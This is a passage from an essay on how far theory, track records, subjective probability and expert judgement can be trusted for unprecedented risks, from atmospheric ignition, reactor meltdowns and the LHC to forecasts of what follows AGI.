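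A margin of 1.6 would not have been enough by itself. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, also at Los Alamos, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to show that experts can make large errors in a well-understood science even when they know the stakes are high. An error of the same size in the atmospheric calculation could have wiped out the margin of 1.6, though it could not have made up for a temperature that was more than 10,000 times too low.

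The 1946 report left open a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way, and recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. The original estimate had overestimated the danger, but nobody could have known this from the measurements available in 1945.

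### How often would a reactor melt down?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the risk of accidents at US nuclear power plants. Commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for a combined total of about 200 years without a meltdown. This record was too short to show that meltdowns were very rare. Even if each reactor had a 1% chance of melting down every year, there would be a 13% chance of no meltdowns in 200 years of combined operation.

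Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his team calculated the probability of a nuclear core melt by analysing how the reactor's parts could fail. They drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. For each system they also drew a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Nobody had seen such an accident, but the team had data on how often pumps and valves failed. They combined these rates to estimate one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

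The calculation depends heavily on whether parts fail independently. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables both. The chance of losing all cooling rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, or 11 times the earlier figure, although the data on individual pumps haven't changed.

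Earlier estimates had varied by many orders of magnitude. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), one contractor in the 1960s put major accidents at up to one in 500 years of operation, while another estimate was as low as one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric calculated that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a common disturbance was less than one in 400 trillion, but experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. In 1973, before doing most of the detailed work, Rasmussen had guessed that the chance of a core melt with serious health effects was about one in a million.

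In 1977 the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had "greatly understated the uncertainty". In Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the industry consultants thought the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. The commission partly rejected the study in January 1979.

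Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause as larger dangers than the sudden break of a huge pipe, which had preoccupied regulators. Wellock credits it with finding weaknesses that led to the accident. Its description of how accidents could happen was more useful than its estimate of their overall probability.

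The operating record has not settled whether that probability was right. US reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since the study, with one core melt. The probability of exactly one melt in 4,000 reactor-years is 16% if the true rate is one in 20,000 and 37% if it is one in 4,000, so the result is only about 2.2 times as likely under the higher rate. Worldwide, at least four more cores have melted, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five melts in that time would also suggest a rate of about one in 4,000. But Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the study didn't cover, and a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, so the five melts are not independent tests of the estimate.

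If a model predicts how often near misses should happen, engineers can also check it against those events without waiting for a meltdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 review of 19,400 incident reports from US plants, which identified 169 events that could have been steps towards a serious accident.

### Why physicists trusted the collider

The LHC makes protons collide at very high energy. Critics feared that the collisions could create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. They also feared that empty space is unstable and that a collision could trigger its collapse.

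Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing collisions like the LHC's since the Earth formed. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimate that a cosmic ray with at least the equivalent of the LHC's collision energy strikes each square centimetre of the Earth's surface about once every 600,000 years. That is about 250,000 a second over the whole planet, or more than 3 × 10²² in 4.5 billion years. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the collider's two largest detectors, so the Earth has survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

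A black hole made by a cosmic ray hitting the Earth, however, would usually be moving fast and might pass through the planet before doing any harm. Two protons that collide head-on in the LHC could leave a slow one that stays in the Earth. Ellis and colleagues answer that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth even if cosmic rays had made them. Neutral ones could escape from the Earth, but not from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. If dangerous neutral black holes existed, they would have destroyed such stars long ago, yet astronomers still see these stars.

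Physicists also have theoretical reasons to think tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once, though nobody has directly observed this. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that an official safety report in 2003 relied on evaporation, while the 2008 report relied mainly on cosmic rays. This made the safety case stronger, because the evidence from dense stars doesn't depend on evaporation. But the 2003 report had already declared that there was no conceivable risk, a stronger claim than its argument justified.

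A similar argument about an earlier collider in New York State contained an unnoticed mistake. Physicists had put the chance of a strangelet disaster there below 2 in a billion per year, partly because the universe had survived so many natural collisions. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom showed that this reasoning ignored the observer selection effect, which is that people can only observe a past in which they survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. The effect distorts the evidence from dense stars less, because people could survive to see a distant star explode. That evidence can't be used to estimate the risk of a collapse of empty space, which would destroy the observers too.

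### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability takes for granted that the calculation is sound. Ord and colleagues express the overall chance of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure that a safety report provides. P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument is flawed.

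Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. The report's figure contributes only a thousandth of the total. A more impressive calculation would hardly change the answer. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but with the same chance of a flaw the total would still be about one in a million.

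A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The strangelet calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The flaw could be in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists didn't yet know about radioactive heating, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

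A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Suppose that either argument, if sound, puts the probability of the event at one in a billion. With the other numbers unchanged, the total probability then falls to about 2 in a billion. But two arguments that share a false assumption can both be wrong for the same reason.

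The weakest part of the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because there is seldom a good way to estimate it. Many flaws leave the conclusion true. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real mistake, and the corrected risk was lower. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the answer in the example would be 2 in a billion instead of one in a million. Ord and colleagues accept this difficulty, but think anyone who assumes a very low chance should argue for it. They also respond to the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous.

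### When theory can replace a track record

The three cases suggest four conditions for trusting a theoretical judgement about a new event. People should agree on the theory. The result should be a bound with a margin wide enough that a moderate error doesn't change the conclusion. People should be able to test the parts separately, including how the parts affect one another. Finally, something close to the experiment should already have happened in nature.

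| Condition | Atmosphere | Reactors | Collider | After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted theory | Yes | For machinery more than for people | Mostly | No |
| Wide margin | Yes, at temperatures a bomb can reach | No | Yes | No |
| Parts tested separately | Partly before the first explosion | Yes, but common causes were a weakness | Yes | Partly |
| Natural experiment | None close | None | Cosmic rays and dense stars | None close |

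An intelligence explosion, like atmospheric ignition, depends on whether a process produces enough to keep itself going. For the atmosphere, losses exceeded gains even with pessimistic assumptions and at temperatures no bomb could reach. For AI research, progress accelerates if the ratio λ / (1 − φ) is above 1, and the central estimates that Tadepalli compared run from 0.83 to 1.89. These are close enough to 1 that a factor-of-two error could reverse the conclusion in either direction. The theory is also disputed, because a shortage of computing power or a limit on parallel research would change the condition itself.

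Tests of separate parts are more promising. Researchers can measure how fast algorithms improve, how much AI speeds up particular tasks, and when extra AI agents stop helping one another. Small accelerations, such as the one METR measured at Anthropic, could provide evidence about larger ones, as near misses at reactors do about accidents. But testing parts separately may miss a problem that affects them all at once, like a fire that disables both of a reactor's pumps. A shortage of chips, for example, could hold up every kind of research at the same time.

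The closest natural experiment to AGI is human evolution, which Yudkowsky preferred to economic history as a comparison. It shows that matter, in the form of a brain, can produce general intelligence on about 20 watts. It doesn't show how quickly minds could improve if they could redesign and copy themselves, because human brains have never been able to do this.

The formula for flawed arguments also has a different effect here, because few people think that any theory of what follows AGI has a 99.9% chance of being sound. Suppose one model gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance and another gives it 95%, but each model has a 30% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the chance of an explosion is 50%. The first forecast rises to about 16%, and the second falls to about 82%. Nearly all of the 16% comes from the guess about what happens if the model is wrong, so refining the model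 would hardly change the forecast.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues, against those who consider such numbers useless, that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert opinion, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to make a judgement about AI without waiting for better evidence, but it doesn't make that judgement as reliable as the one about the atmosphere.

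### Do physical and computational limits help?

Some theory applies to every future AI. No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated in 1961. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine whether every possible program will eventually stop. In theory there is also an upper limit on machine intelligence, an idealised agent called Universal AI that no real computer could run. People who find such limits useful point out that these limits meet the first condition better than any model of AI research does, and that they rule out literally infinite growth.

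Physical constraints can also limit how long some kinds of growth could last. Hanson's growth modes suggested that the world economy might one day double every eight weeks. Earth receives roughly 10,000 times as much power from sunlight as people now use, enough for about 13 doublings of energy use. If energy use doubled along with output, an economy running on that sunlight would need all of it within about two years. Growth could then continue only if the economy used energy more efficiently or found other sources, including sunlight in space.

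The objection is that the limits are too far from current hardware to help anyone choose between forecasts. Landauer's minimum at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased 1,000 bits, the chip would use about 240,000 times the minimum. The minimum doesn't apply to operations that erase nothing, so a computer designed to avoid erasing bits might use even less energy.

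Suppose a limit of this size also capped capability in the earlier comparison of exponential and hyperbolic growth. The hyperbolic curve would reach the cap of 240,000 shortly after year 14, when the exponential would be at only about 1,200. The limit would stop the hyperbolic curve from reaching infinity, but by then the two forecasts would already differ by a factor of 200. Turing's result is no more help, because it also applies to human experts, and an AI could outperform all of them without solving a problem that no program can solve.

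Practical limits, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, could slow progress after AGI long before the laws of physics would. But these limits depend on present methods, which a more capable AI might improve. A forecaster can therefore be confident about the physical limits but not about the practical ones, which would decide the pace.

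## Does a probability for a one-off event mean anything?

Forecasters give probabilities for what follows AGI even though neither past cases nor theory can supply them. Superintelligence, for example, will either follow AGI within two years or not, and nobody can rerun those years to see how often it does. Some philosophers think a probability for a single event refers to nothing. Others think it refers to a feature of the world or to the forecaster's confidence.

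### Frequencies and propensities

On the frequency view, a probability is a proportion. The probability that a newborn is a boy is the share of newborns who are boys. This leaves little room for the probability of a single event, because even a fair coin, if tossed only once, comes up heads in either 0% or 100% of its tosses.

The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this consequence. He defined probability as the value that a frequency approaches in an endless series of trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* reports his view that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". By the same reasoning, the probability that superintelligence will follow AGI within two years would be meaningless, not just unknown. Critics reply that his definition excludes far too much, because even a million people are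 not an endless series and so, strictly, have no probability of death either.

On the propensity view, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result. Karl Popper proposed this in 1957, partly to make sense of statements in physics such as "this radium atom has a one-half chance of decaying within 1,600 years". Some versions tie the tendency to what would happen over many repetitions, but others allow it for a single occasion. On the second kind, the state of the world's laboratories, chips and governments on the day AGI arrived could fix a real chance of superintelligence within two years, whether or not anyone knew what it was.

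Physicists can estimate a radium atom's chance of decaying because they can observe enormous numbers of identical atoms, but nobody could do the same for AGI. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that statements about single-case propensities can't be tested, and other critics say that "propensity" names the tendency without explaining it. Even if the propensity view is correct, it doesn't help forecasters estimate the probability of a particular outcome after AGI.

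### Degrees of belief and a sure loss

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti took a probability to be a degree of belief. De Finetti measured it by betting prices, a method that works whether or not the event can be repeated. If Clara thinks $30 is a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens, her probability for the event is 30%.

Clara's beliefs do have to fit together. Suppose she gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in the first year after AGI and a 30% chance of arriving in the second, but only a 40% chance of arriving within two years. At her own prices, she buys a first-year ticket for $20 and a second-year ticket for $30, and sells a bookmaker a two-year ticket for $40. She has spent $10 more than she received.

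| Superintelligence arrives | Clara collects | Clara pays out | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first year | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| In the second year | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| Later or never | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

Clara loses $10 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Nobody can construct one against a person whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. Clara could avoid this loss by raising her two-year figure to 50%.

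She could also escape by changing all three figures to 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.2%. Coherence rules out contradictions, but it leaves people free to hold very different beliefs about AGI. Ramsey therefore asked more of a reasonable belief. He said that if someone habitually expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, the best degree of belief for them to have is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. Applying that standard requires many similar cases. On Ramsey's view, a forecaster can state a meaningful probability for a one-off event, but to judge whether it is a good one we would need to know how well the same habits of thought had done elsewhere.

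Literal bets also work badly for disasters, since nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. Some later philosophers avoid this problem by asking only what odds a person regards as fair.

Timothy Williamson defends another kind of probability, which measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim regardless of what anyone believes. In a criminal investigation, for example, the evidence may point strongly to one suspect even if every detective is convinced that another did it. People who ask whether a 10% risk of AI catastrophe is "justified" often seem to mean something like this. Williamson gives no procedure for measuring this kind of probability, and some philosophers doubt that it exists.

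### Knight and Keynes

Economists have worried more about when anyone can calculate a probability than about what a probability is. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either from calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the maker can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

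He then conceded, in a passage that people who cite him often leave out, that the difference between risk and uncertainty doesn't affect what people do when only a single decision is at issue. They turn their opinion into a fraction and feel the same way about it as about any other odds. He qualified this by noting that an observer can group a person's judgements and get some idea of how good they are, which is roughly what prediction tournaments now do. He also thought that sensible people seldom treat a decision as completely isolated unless their whole fortune or life depends on it. The decision to build a superintelligence might be such an exception, because everyone's fortune or life could depend on it.

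In his article *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) distinguished degrees of uncertainty. Roulette isn't uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of wealthy people in the society of 1970. On these matters, he wrote, there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability: "We simply do not know." His examples of the invention and the wealthy are close to questions that people now ask about AGI.

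Keynes also saw that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had multiplied every advantage by its probability. He was criticizing economists who took the calculation seriously, but he didn't think all opinions on such matters were equally good. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads him as holding that people can find grounds for belief under uncertainty by drawing on several lines of argument and considering how much weight each deserves. In 1937 someone could have had good reasons to think a European war likely without being able to justify a probability of 60% rather than 70%.

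### The case against AI risk probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of AI catastrophe. They have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they don't mind if researchers or companies make such forecasts. But a government that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, harms people who would have benefited from them, and owes those people a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept.

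They consider three ways a forecaster could provide one. An inductive estimate starts from past cases, but they think AI extinction has no suitable reference class. They accept that suitability is a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data is used, which an insurer can tolerate, but we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence.

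A deductive estimate starts from a model of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, some forecasters have estimated how much computation the human brain performs and assumed that AGI would need about as much. Even if they were right, this would help predict when AGI will arrive, but not what it would do.

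That leaves subjective estimation, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

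### Can a track record reveal exaggerated risks?

A good record on other questions might be a reason to trust a forecaster more, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that overestimating the probability of rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score, each would need to answer about a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

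Those figures overstate the problem. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, her estimates were probably too high, because that result had only a 5% chance if they were right. The more serious problem is that the 300 events would be things like bank failures and floods, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI.

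Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They also give a weaker reason, which is that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range because the log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Under a proper score, she does best on average by reporting the mean, about 1 in 200. That is much closer to the higher figure, but it isn't inflated, because it is also the probability she should use in a decision.

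Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less well to the speed of progress after AGI than to extinction. They say that little evidence could change anyone's mind about extinction, and few people in the tournament did change theirs. On speed, however, METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to change their dates within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects if the question has a clear answer and measures something important.

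### Decisions imply odds

A common reply to the sceptics is that people who decline to state a probability still act as if they had one. Ramsey observed that in a sense every decision is a bet. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and might prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. On a simple cost-benefit comparison, the programme is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 10,000. A government that rejects it because the probabilities are unreliable is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that.

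This reply is correct, but it shows only which side of 1 in 10,000 the government's choice falls on. It doesn't show that the government has a probability in mind, let alone a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the burden of proof is on the people who want to restrict others' freedom. That principle is reasonable for a ban on open models, but it has less force against a research grant, and it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

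A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another objection, that uncertainty about the risk is also a problem for their own position. They say that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of this. They recommend policies that would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also check that the policies would be adequate if the risk were high.

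Another reader pointed out that a single figure for the chance of catastrophe is the wrong input for policy, since policy depends on how much an action would change that chance. If astronomers were certain that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they could put the risk at almost zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme because of that estimate. We can estimate the asteroid risk without any human action, but there is no such baseline for AI because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. As a result, two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may be assuming very different precautions.

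### A range instead of a number

In the discussion of *AI 2027*, some people argued for a middle position between giving a single number and refusing to give any. They think beliefs about AGI should be probabilistic but imprecise, so that a person might put the chance of a catastrophe between 1% and 40% without favouring any figure in that range. She would buy a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens for less than $1 and sell one for more than $40, but she wouldn't commit to buying or selling at prices in between.

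Their reason is that an intuition is only as accurate as the process that produced it. Forecasters have had plenty of feedback on elections and some on AI benchmarks, but almost none on AGI or superintelligence, and the subject is unusually complicated. It would be surprising if they could distinguish a 10% chance from a 15% chance by intuition. On this view, the range of probabilities should widen gradually as events become less like those the forecaster has experience with. It doesn't have to run from 0% to 100%, so a forecaster can still say that some outcomes are more likely than others.

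Opponents reply that forecasters have coped fairly well with events that were unusual in their own time, so there is no point at which numerical forecasts suddenly stop being useful. Supporters of ranges agree that there is no such point. But success with unusual elections and wars shows only that people can forecast those fields with some accuracy, and it is unclear how much of that accuracy would carry over to superintelligence.

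A wide range of probabilities can still settle some decisions. For example, the same $10 trillion disaster might have a probability between 1% and 40%. Safety testing would cost $5 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. A long pause in AI development would cost $200 billion and remove half of it.

| Measure | Cost | Expected benefit at 1% | Expected benefit at 40% | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
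| Safety testing | $5 billion | $10 billion | $400 billion | 0.5% |
| Long pause | $200 billion | $50 billion | $2,000 billion | 4% |

Testing is worthwhile at every probability in the range, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% can agree to do it. The pause isn't worthwhile at 1% but is clearly worthwhile at 40%. Someone who insisted on a single figure of 10% would approve the pause with more confidence than the evidence supports. Someone who keeps the whole range needs a further rule to decide whether to pause.

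The ends of the range raise the same problem as a single number. If the lower end were 0.3% instead of 1%, the decision about testing would be open too, and it is hard to say what evidence could tell 0.3% from 1%. New evidence may also fail to narrow the range. An observation four times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not would raise 1% to about 3.9% and 40% to about 73%, which only just leaves the decision about the pause open. And a person so cautious that her range ran from 0% to 100% could never narrow it, because no evidence can change a probability of 0% or 100%.

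### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

All these methods, including the range, work only if people know which outcomes to assign probabilities to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often don't know this for advanced AI. Knight's uncertainty concerns events that people can list but can't assign probabilities to. A regulator who assesses a new drug doesn't know how often it will damage the liver, but she knows what liver damage is and how to test for it. With AI, some of the possible harms may not have occurred to anyone.

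Carpenter and colleagues divide harmful events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. They want to move events out of the last group as fast as possible, and they base their proposal on terrorism insurance. A US government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind. For AI, they propose that one team write similarly detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. An agency would combine the results, publish them and start again with a new scenario.

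A scenario that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $400 billion adds $2 billion a year to expected losses. In the mathematical model that Carpenter and colleagues use, an analyst who relies on history may still notice such an event. If she has a 25% chance of noticing it, she will leave out $1.5 billion of the $2 billion on average.

The method can make people consider harms they would otherwise have missed, but the estimates for those harms are still subjective, and the underwriters never find out what an imagined disaster would have cost. To account for the underwriters' mistakes, Carpenter and colleagues first assume that errors about losses average out to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is true of people who estimate AI risks. Carpenter and colleagues later consider underwriters who are too anxious. They also warn that a team with a long list of scenarios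 may become overconfident and underestimate what the list leaves out.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, asks how a rational person should treat possibilities she can't yet describe. When Iceland built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative. Hydropower's much smaller effect on the climate was one of the best reasons for choosing it, but the people deciding didn't know to consider the climate.

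An obvious remedy is to add "none of the above" to the list and give it a probability. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can form a clear idea of everything she has left out, so they recommend a more modest entry that covers the possibilities she suspects she has missed. Such an entry can change a decision. Suppose a government is considering cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The outcomes it can list have a combined probability of 90% and an average value of +10. It gives the remaining 10% to surprises, with an expected average value of −120. The overall value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3, so the government declines, even though the listed outcomes are good on average.

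Steele and Stefánsson suggest basing those last two inputs on experience, such as the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies, since no calculation supplies them. This brings back the problem of choosing a reference class. They also defend one rule of consistency. Suppose a woman planning a trip to the beach gives 40% to sun, 40% to cloud and 20% to some weather she hasn't thought of. If she expects that she will, on average, consider it 30% likely once she thinks of it, she should say 30% now. The rule assumes that nothing else about her changes in the meantime. It doesn't determine whether 20% or 30% is right, and Steele and Stefánsson find no general rule for how she should revise the other figures when she realises that the missing possibility is mist.

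*Unawareness as a computational constraint* offers a more optimistic view, in which people overlook possibilities because they haven't had time to work out what follows from what they already know. With enough thought, they can make the chance that they have missed something as small as they like, and ordinary probabilities are then adequate. This describes a chess player who knows all the rules but fails to see a move, but it fits less well for an early factory owner who had never heard of the greenhouse effect, because he probably wouldn't have discovered it however long he thought about his factory.

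Unknown possibilities don't affect every choice. Steele and Stefánsson point out that someone choosing a pension fund can ignore a meteorite that would wipe out all the funds equally. Similarly, surprises from AI may matter little to a regulator choosing between two versions of a safety test. They would matter a great deal in a choice between building a superintelligence soon and waiting ten years, because the surprises would probably be very different in the two cases. The probability someone assigns to "none of the above" could decide that choice.

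## How much is expert judgement worth without feedback?

Every way of estimating the probability of what follows AGI depends on somebody's judgement, whether to choose a reference class, guess how likely a model is to be wrong or decide how much to allow for surprises. The obvious people to ask are experts on AI. In some fields experts make excellent judgements they can hardly explain, while in others they do no better than amateurs, and psychologists have a fairly good idea why.

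### Which experts have reliable intuition?

Kahneman and another psychologist, Gary Klein, started with opposite views of expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders who noticed the signs that a house was about to collapse. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

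In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that intuition is reliable only when a situation offers dependable cues and people have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do. Stock traders lack dependable cues, because a share's current price already reflects any public information that could predict its future price.

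Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether they meet the conditions for reliable judgement. Confidence depends largely on how well their information fits together, so a consistent story based on thin evidence can feel convincing. Most experts are also good at only part of their job. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail.

An AI researcher may have excellent intuition about which experiments will work, since she often learns the answer within days. She has had no such feedback on AGI. The cues she relies on could also mislead her once AI does the research, because she learned them from research that people did.

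These conditions apply to intuition rather than to explicit reasoning. The physicists who calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere didn't need practice with similar cases, because other physicists could check their steps. Forecasts of what follows AGI usually mix intuition with explicit reasoning, since the inputs to a model are often someone's intuitive guesses.

### Tetlock's long-range forecasts

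In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). He spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically made a forecast by dividing 100% between "no change", "more" and "less" of something such as a country's defence spending.

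Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Events that the experts considered impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they considered nearly certain did not happen. Simple statistical rules, such as extending the recent trend, were more accurate than the experts. Experts who drew on many ideas beat those who explained everything with one big theory. This is a warning for anyone whose view of AGI rests entirely on recursive self-improvement or entirely on bottlenecks.

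Kahneman and Klein note that the experts did no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible, since twentieth-century history would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The evidence shows only that these experts had no advantage, and some long-range questions may be easier than others.

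In a 2023 paper on "slow-motion variables in world politics", Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster for borders, where specialists had no short-run advantage, than for nuclear weapons.

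That is evidence that expertise can last for decades. But Tetlock and his colleagues chose to ask about things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. A country needs years to develop a nuclear bomb, and specialists can watch it build reactors and recruit engineers. People who predict an intelligence explosion expect far less warning.

### Ninety-five predictions and a survey

In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. Experts disagreed with one another by decades, and their predictions looked much like those of amateurs and like earlier ones that had already failed. Both experts and amateurs most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

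Someone who says "in 20 years" every year will be right exactly once, even if she knows nothing about the subject. The sample isn't ideal, because people who publish a date may differ from those who don't, and the predictions were about arrival rather than what comes afterwards. Still, the experts' predictions resembled the amateurs', which suggests that the experts didn't know much about the date.

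Surveys avoid part of that problem by asking many researchers the same question. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Sarma and colleagues point out that this was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey only one year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

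ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so researchers had a good reason to change their minds. But a forecaster who uses all her evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise her forecast. If she expects next year's news to move her date earlier, she should move it now. Sarma and colleagues find that forecast dates have moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that people have been reacting too slowly, though a short run of them could be chance.

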